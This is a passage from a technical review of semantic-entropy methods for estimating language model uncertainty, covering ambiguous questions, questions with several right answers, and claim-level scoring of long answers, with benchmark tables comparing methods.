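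Using the grading wording for both steps would remove that mismatch. But the judge would then have to guess how much detail the user needs, and different judges may guess differently. The judge may also need to know more about the subject, since someone who doesn't know what encephalitis is can't tell that the spinal cord matters.

Setting the level of detail in the prompt deals with the problem before grouping starts. The *Nature* prompt specified "a single brief but complete sentence", which limits length but leaves the model free to give a year or a full date. An instruction such as "give only the year" works well when all the questions have the same form, as when software fills in a database field. When the questions vary, someone has to choose the level of detail for each one.

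Asking for the wrong level of detail makes the entropy misleading. If a model consistently dates an event to 1998 but varies on the day, asking for the full date would produce several different answers and high entropy, even when the user needs only the year. Asking only for the year would hide this uncertainty from a user who needs the day.

### Do people agree on sameness?

Most human data on grouping answers by meaning compare a language model judge's groupings with a person's. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which such judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Most errors came from putting wordy refusals with the same meaning into different groups, and the judges rarely misgrouped substantive answers.

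McCabe and colleagues report less favourable figures. For some of their questions, the human annotator put all 100 sampled answers in one group. GPT-4o-mini matched only 80% of the pairs of answers to these questions on average, and DeBERTaV3 matched 89%. By that annotator's standard, the remaining pairs were false splits. But only one person sorted the answers, and a second might have separated some of them, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement is due to errors by the judging models.

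The closest evidence on agreement between people comes from MultiNLI, where individual labels matched the majority 88.7% of the time. Those labels cover entailment between ordinary sentences, so agreement could be higher for short answers to a clear question or lower for answers that differ in detail. If two people sorted a few dozen sets of answers from the intended use, their disagreements would show where the instructions need to specify the level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues also strongly recommend checking real examples before using the method in production.

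### Questions with several right answers

Even with perfect grouping, answers may spread over several meanings either because the model doesn't know the answer or because the question has more than one good answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible. A model that gives each year half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, although it may know all the facts.

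Unlike the Eagles question, which has two readings, some questions have one clear reading but many right answers. "Name a continent on Earth" has seven right answers, and a model that chose among them evenly would have an entropy of 1.95 nats. POTATO, a question set built by McCabe and colleagues, includes questions with up to 722 acceptable answers. One of its questions asks for a piece of music by Beethoven. If ten samples named ten different Beethoven pieces, the discrete score would reach its maximum of 2.30 nats, even though every answer would be right.

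Dividing the score by the logarithm of the number of acceptable answers wouldn't correct for this. On POTATO, the number of acceptable answers to a question had little correlation with the number of meanings that GPT-4o-mini produced in 100 samples. For example, a model asked to name a piece by Beethoven may give the same famous one every time, even though he wrote many others.

Lin and colleagues argue that total uncertainty should still rank questions by the model's ignorance if the questions are about equally open-ended. That condition roughly holds for trivia sets where each question has one answer, but not when users mix requests for facts with requests for examples.

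### How the measures perform on such questions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it. One example in the instructions for writing these questions changes "the Jammu region" to "that region". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and graduate students checked and often rewrote them.

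The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy. The last column combines the first and third kinds of question, and any definite answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong.

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
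| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

Questions with several right answers worsened uncertainty estimates most for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, which were also the most accurate models. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while larger ones have learned several and alternate between them. If so, the problem will grow as models learn more.

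Averaged over the five models, all 16 measures in the test did worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. Asking GPT-4.1 how likely its answer was to be right gave an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one right answer but only 0.625 on questions with several. In a smaller test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, performance also fell as the other sources of uncertainty were added.

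Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. The models usually picked one reading and answered it, so their samples could agree even though the question had no definite answer. They asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, partly because they were instructed to provide only the answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* concludes that ambiguity lowers uncertainty scores, meaning that ambiguous questions score lower than clear questions answered wrongly. For semantic entropy, the size of this effect depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so the ranking of ambiguous questions alone can be calculated from the AUROCs and error counts. With Llama, an ambiguous question scored higher than a correctly answered clear one about 73% of the time, compared with 85% for a wrongly answered clear one. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 71% and 73%, so semantic entropy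 distinguished ambiguous questions from correctly answered clear ones almost as well as it distinguished wrongly answered ones.

*MAQA* (2024), which supplied the original questions for these sets, found a similar contrast between questions with several right answers and ambiguous questions. AUROC dropped much more on its own data than on AmbigQA when questions had several right answers instead of one. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer.

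### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

If sampled answers differ because the question is ambiguous, a system can ask the user what it means, but if they differ because the model lacks knowledge, the system should search for the answer or decline to give one. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question or the data aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's limited knowledge epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't distinguish the two.

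One way to separate them is to fix the reading of the question and check whether the spread remains. If Y is the meaning of the answer to question x, and C is a clarified version of the question, then

H(Y | x) = average of H(Y | x, C) over C + I(Y; C | x)

The first term on the right is the entropy that remains once the reading is fixed, which counts as ignorance. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the reading, which measures how much the answer depends on the reading and counts as ambiguity. The table applies the formula to four cases in which all readings are equally likely.

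| Case | Total entropy (nats) | Left after fixing the reading | Due to the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, each answered with certainty | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One reading, even split between a right and a wrong answer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two readings, each with an even split between two answers of its own | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One reading, even split between two right answers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

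In the first case, asking "In which season?" or "In which calendar year?" settles the Eagles question, and the entropy drops to 0. In the second, clarifying the question doesn't help, so the entropy stays at 0.69.

The last row shows a limit of the approach. A request to name a continent is already clear, so the model's answers stay spread over several right ones after clarification, and the formula counts that spread as ignorance. The formula separates ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty, but it doesn't distinguish a model that knows several right answers from one that is guessing.

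The formula has the same form as the one Wei and colleagues used to pool answers from several models, but with clarified questions in place of models. A large disagreement term is now a sign that the original question was ambiguous, rather than that some of the models lack knowledge.

### Generating the clarifications

A model that always picks the same reading shows no spread when it answers the original question repeatedly, so the software has to supply the other readings. Hou and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024, with hard clusters of answers. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, replace the clusters with degrees of similarity:

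1. A language model writes up to ten clarified versions of the question. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one version asks about teams and another about players.
2. The model under test answers each version ten times.
3. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, and a kernel turns the vectors into a similarity matrix.
4. The von Neumann entropy of the matrix for all the answers together is the total uncertainty.
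5. The average entropy of the separate matrices for each version is the part due to ignorance. Subtracting it from the total leaves the part due to ambiguity, which can't be negative because von Neumann entropy is concave: mixing distributions never gives less entropy than their average.

In the baseball example, if every answer about teams is the New York Yankees and every answer about players is Yogi Berra, the ignorance part is 0 and all the uncertainty comes from ambiguity. The size of the ambiguity part depends on the kernel. Two equally likely readings give 0.69 nats only if their answers have a similarity of 0. If an embedding model gave "2017" and "2018" a similarity of 0.9, the Eagles question would score only 0.20 nats.

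Walha and colleagues tested the method on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and Llama 4 Maverick, and used GPT-4o to write the clarifications. All figures in the table are AUROCs. The first four rows show how well the ambiguity part separated ambiguous questions or instructions from clear ones, and the last four show how well the total predicted wrong answers.

| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Clarifications with hard clusters | Clarifications with a kernel |
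|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Llama 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Llama 4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Llama 4 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
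| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Llama 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on AmbigQA, so it is a poor detector of ambiguity in realistic questions. Clarifications improved results on both ambiguity tests, but the large gains came on AmbigInst, a synthetic set of ambiguous instructions. Llama 4's best result on the 200 AmbigQA questions was only 0.60.

Most of the improvement in predicting wrong answers also appeared with hard clusters, so it came mainly from the clarifications and the extra samples. The clarification methods used up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten. These rows also use total uncertainty, so they don't test whether the method separates ambiguity from ignorance. Walha and colleagues didn't test the ignorance part by itself.

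The quality of the clarifications probably matters a lot. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) applied the same decomposition to smaller models that wrote their own clarifications, five per question. The ambiguity part detected labelled ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63. Azizi notes that a generated clarification may not resolve the ambiguity. For example, a question about the capital of South Africa has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government. If a clarification only rewords the question, the model may still alternate between the capitals, and the formula will count that variation as ignorance.

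Azizi tested the ignorance part of the uncertainty separately, on how well it identified questions for which none of the 50 sampled answers matched the reference. Averaged over four random splits of the data, it did better than total uncertainty in 15 of 17 combinations of model and question set, but raised AUROC by only 0.012 on average. Separating the two sources of uncertainty therefore improved error detection only slightly in that test, which used five times the usual number of samples.

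## Why long answers defeat whole-answer grouping

A request for a biography is an extreme case of a question with several right answers. Two accurate paragraphs about the same person can differ in which facts they include, their order and their level of detail without contradicting each other. Semantic entropy does poorly on such text, as it did on the long factual answers in Agnimo and colleagues' comparison.

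### How the score saturates

Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims, and the model makes each claim one way with probability 0.9 and another way with probability 0.1. Two sampled answers agree on a given claim with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they agree on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or 0.14. The entropies of independent claims add up, so the true entropy is 10 × 0.325 = 3.25 nats. The discrete score from ten samples can't exceed 2.30 nats, and reaching 3.25 would take at least 26 samples.

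The table compares this steady model with a shaky one that makes each claim one way 60% of the time and another way 40%. The scores are averages over many batches of ten samples, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Claims per answer | Steady model: true entropy | Steady model: score | Shaky model: true entropy | Shaky model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 1.74 | 6.73 | 2.29 |
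| 25 | 8.13 | 2.26 | 16.83 | 2.30 |

With one claim per answer, the scores are only slightly too low, because of the usual small-sample bias. With ten claims, the score still separates the two models, but it shows only about a sixth of the true difference between them. With 25 claims, the difference in scores almost disappears, because in roughly three batches out of four the steady model's ten answers would all differ, giving the same 2.30 as the shaky model's. Answers of this length are ordinary, and Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report about 25 claims per answer in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*.

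The score also depends on the answer's length. A one-claim answer split evenly between two meanings has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a ten-claim answer can reach 1.74 nats even if each claim is fairly reliable. A system that used the same cut-off for both would refuse the longer answer first, although its individual claims are more reliable.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* gives a theoretical version of this limit. For its clustering step, the error in the entropy estimate vanishes only if the number of meanings grows more slowly than the number of samples. If nearly every new sample forms a new cluster, more sampling doesn't help. The paper's simulations use answers that list several hobbies, which match only if they list the same hobbies. Choosing three hobbies from ten already gives 120 possible meanings.

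Even an exact entropy for the whole answer would not show which claims are uncertain. An entropy of 3.25 nats could come from ten slightly doubtful claims, or from nine certain claims and one that the model is guessing among 26 possibilities. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example answer with nine claims, of which eight are right and one, a price of $1,699, is wrong. A warning on the whole answer would cast doubt on the eight correct claims and wouldn't point the user to the price.

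### Omissions, order and length

The score can saturate even when every answer is correct. Suppose the model knows ten relevant facts and mentions each one in 80% of its answers. Two answers then contain the same selection of facts only 2% of the time, and the average score from ten samples is 2.18 nats.

If one answer contains every fact in the other and adds more, the strict test separates the two, while the non-defeating rule matches them. But only a third of the pairs in this example are like this. In the rest, each answer has a fact that the other lacks, so entailment fails in both directions.

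Two answers can also address different parts of the same matter. In Da and colleagues' example about students who became heroes, one answer lists three names and the other says that three students became heroes. These answers are compatible, but their similarity is close to 0 whether software measures it by entailment or by shared words.

Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if a model generates the next sentence of a biography several times, one version may describe the person's family and another their profession. The entropy then measures uncertainty about which fact the model will mention next, much as string entropy measures uncertainty about wording.

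Long answers also differ from the judge's training data, MultiNLI, which consists mostly of single sentences. A long paragraph can agree with another on one point, omit a second and contradict a third, so none of the three labels fits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Luq* that older similarity measures gave unexpectedly high values for all pairs of long answers. A judge with the same tendency would merge answers that conflict, making the score too low instead of too high. Either error makes it harder to tell good answers from bad ones.

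### The repair in the *Nature* study

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues stopped comparing whole answers and compared short answers to questions about each claim instead. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model receives the claim and the text before it, and writes three questions that the claim might answer. It does this twice, giving six questions.
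3. The original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the user's request and the biography up to that point.
4. For each question, an NLI model groups the three answers together with the original claim, and the software computes the discrete semantic entropy of these four texts.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Suppose the claim is "She was born in Leeds in 1931", one of the questions is "Where was she born?", and the answers are Leeds, Leeds and York. The claim and the two matching answers form a cluster of three, York forms a cluster of one, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The non-defeating rule is needed here because the claim entails "Leeds", but "Leeds" doesn't entail the year. Strict two-way entailment would therefore separate the claim from an answer that confirms it.

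Including the claim also detects cases in which the new answers agree with one another but not with the biography. If all three new answers were York, the entropy would again be 0.56, whereas it would be 0 without the claim. But 0.56 is oddly low for this case, because three answers that contradict the claim are a much stronger sign of error than one stray answer. Both cases get the same score because both split the four texts three to one.

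GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer these questions. Three refusals would match one another and give an entropy of only 0.56 nats, so missing knowledge would look like near-agreement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assign the maximum uncertainty if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

The researchers tested the method on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies averaged 442 characters, about a paragraph each. They contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers labelled false by hand. For one baseline, they asked GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. For the other, a version of P(True), they showed GPT-4 the newly generated answers as brainstormed ideas and asked ten times whether the original answer was true. The share of "yes" replies was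 the confidence score.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both baselines. It also gave the highest accuracy when the system rejected up to about 20% of the claims, but P(True) was slightly more accurate beyond that. The test had only 45 false and 105 true claims, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. The real uncertainty is larger because claims about the same person aren't independent.

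Farquhar and colleagues agreed with the list of claims in every case, but they identify writing the questions as the main source of error. A good question must target the claim without giving away its content, so the prompt forbids yes-or-no questions and any specific fact from the claim. A set of three questions sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim, so they ran the prompt twice. Averaging can also hide a problem that only one question exposes. If five questions score 0 and the sixth scores the maximum of 1.39 nats, the claim's score is 0.23.

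Each claim takes two calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them. An average biography in this test has about seven claims, so it takes roughly 144 calls, including the one that lists the claims. Scoring the whole biography with ordinary semantic entropy would take ten samples.

### LUQ: checking each sentence against the other samples

LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, needs no questions. Zhang and colleagues sample several full answers, split each one into sentences, and use an NLI model to test how far each of the other answers supports each sentence. If pₑ and p_c are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction,

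support for a sentence = pₑ / (pₑ + p_c)

The confidence in an answer is an average taken over its sentences and then over all the other answers. The uncertainty about the question is 1 minus the average confidence across all the answers.

Having the model compare each sentence with a whole answer avoids several problems of grouping. The order of the facts doesn't matter, and an omission affects only the sentence whose fact is missing. Because the score is an average and not a count of distinct texts, it doesn't reach a ceiling as answers grow longer.

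Leaving out "neutral" can make an unrelated answer count as support. If another answer doesn't mention the person's education, the NLI model might give a sentence about it probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. The formula then gives a support of 0.67. Bouchard and colleagues later found that the plain entailment probability, 0.02 here, detected false claims better in all ten combinations of model and question set they tested.

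Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies of at least 100 words. They measured the correlation between each uncertainty score and the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supported, so a correlation of −1 would be ideal. The table covers the three open models, for which they could also compute semantic entropy. SelfCheckNLI, an earlier method, checks the sentences of a single answer against the other samples.

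| Score | Yi-34B | Tulu-2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | −0.74 | −0.78 | −0.72 |
| SelfCheckNLI | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
| Eigenvalue sum | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Number of clusters | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

Semantic entropy was still informative about these answers, but much less so than LUQ. LUQ and SelfCheckNLI performed similarly, which suggests that most of the gain comes from checking sentences separately rather than from the exact formula. The plain cluster count did worst, as expected from the saturation argument.

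Refusing to answer the 15% of questions with the highest LUQ scores raised the average factual accuracy of GPT-3.5's remaining answers from 68% to 75%, and that of Yi-34B's from 56% to 63%. LUQ's correlation with factual accuracy was weaker for GPT-4, at −0.60. GPT-4 declined to write 13% of the biographies, mostly of obscure people, so the test left out the most uncertain cases.

Two variants did better than the original LUQ. LUQ-Atomic splits answers into single facts instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with the best-matching sentence of the other answer, so the NLI model processes shorter texts.

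### Later comparisons

The 2025 and 2026 tests confirm that uncertainty scores work better on claims than on whole answers, but they give less support to the question-writing step. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, took 19 scores designed for short answers and adapted them to the claims in long answers. The least effective strategy paired each claim with the user's original question. Its flaw for semantic entropy is that every claim in the answer would get the same score.

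Their best strategy was to write a question for each claim, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If the new answer didn't match the claim, the claim automatically got the highest uncertainty, which fixes the three-to-one problem in the *Nature* score. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always worked better than using one. The scores still ranked claims noticeably less well than they ranked short trivia answers.

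Bouchard and colleagues compared whole-answer and claim-based scores on the same biographies, with ten additional samples per question. They reversed semantic entropy so that a higher score means more confidence. The next table shows the correlation between confidence in an answer and the share of its claims that were right, so higher correlations are better. BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match in an embedding space.

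| Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim in the other answers | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy of answers to a question per claim | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore between whole answers | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy of whole answers | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

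Whole-answer semantic entropy was the weakest of the four for every model. BERTScore also compares whole answers, yet it came close to the claim-based score for both GPT models. So much of the loss seems to come from forcing long answers into hard groups, not just from comparing them whole.

Claim-level scores outperformed whole-answer scores less consistently on a second set of questions, about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The best correlation for each model was only 0.37 to 0.62, and for GPT-4o mini it came from a whole-answer score, the probability that two answers don't contradict each other.

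Support from the other answers identified individual false claims in the biographies with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79. The best question-based score had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65, worse than asking the model how confident it was. This seems to conflict with the *Nature* result, in which question-based scoring did better than direct self-assessment.

One explanation is that Bouchard and colleagues split answers into smaller claims, which are hard to turn into questions. They give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so varied replies don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The full sentence lists all her professions and is easier to turn into a question, since one can ask for the whole list. Farquhar and colleagues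 used larger claims. The 2026 results support this explanation, because question-based scores did better on sentences than on claims in most cases, even though errors in sentences are generally harder to detect.

The 2026 version also differed from the *Nature* procedure in ways that probably weakened it. It used one question per claim instead of six, and it compared the new answers only with one another, so a claim would look certain if the model consistently gave an answer that contradicted the biography. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against this simplified version but weaker evidence against the *Nature* procedure.

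The computation required is a clearer disadvantage. The table shows how many text generations are needed to score an existing answer with 25 claims, including one generation to list the claims.

| Method | Extra generations |
|---|---|
| Support for each claim, five samples | 6 |
| Support for each claim, ten samples | 11 |
| One question per claim, six answers each | 176 |
| *Nature* settings: six questions per claim, three answers each | 501 |

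Checking support also takes 250 NLI comparisons with ten samples, but these use a small model. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from more than five samples. Another claim-level method, from Dentan and colleagues, reduces computation by looking for contradictions among the tokens the model considered while writing, so it needs no new samples. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores each claim by its position in a graph that links claims to sampled answers.

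Claim scores also let a system remove doubtful claims and keep the rest of the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this would remove about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust the shortened text too much, because it no longer shows where the model was unsure.

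### When the samples agree on a false story

The claims in a real answer depend on one another, which can make long answers look too consistent as well as too varied. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a person's profession wrong and then invented a career to match. Its other samples contained similar stories, so comparing them would have suggested high confidence. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied.

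The *Nature* procedure only partly avoids this problem, because its prompt includes the biography up to the claim. If an early sentence calls someone a painter, the model may give consistent answers about paintings that don't exist. In Chakrabarti's results, semantic entropy is about a third lower on false claims that directly follow another false claim, which points to the same danger.

In IUQ, the model writes up to three questions per claim, answers each one several times without access to the earlier text, and estimates how far the answers contradict the claims made so far. This contradiction averaged 32% in biographies by Mistral Small and 7% in those by GPT-4o. IUQ combines it with the share of sampled answers that support the claim. A contradicted claim also raises the uncertainty of the claims that follow. The printed formula multiplies support by contradiction, which would give an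 unsupported claim an uncertainty of zero, so the code behind the results presumably combines them differently.

| AUROC for individual claims, average of six models | Biographies | Varied topics |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the other samples | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Token entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |

Questions therefore seem useful as a supplement to checking support, but not a replacement for it. The gain of 0.02 to 0.03 takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues scored 485 long answers by GPT-4o by generating 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers, or about 126 short answers for each long one.
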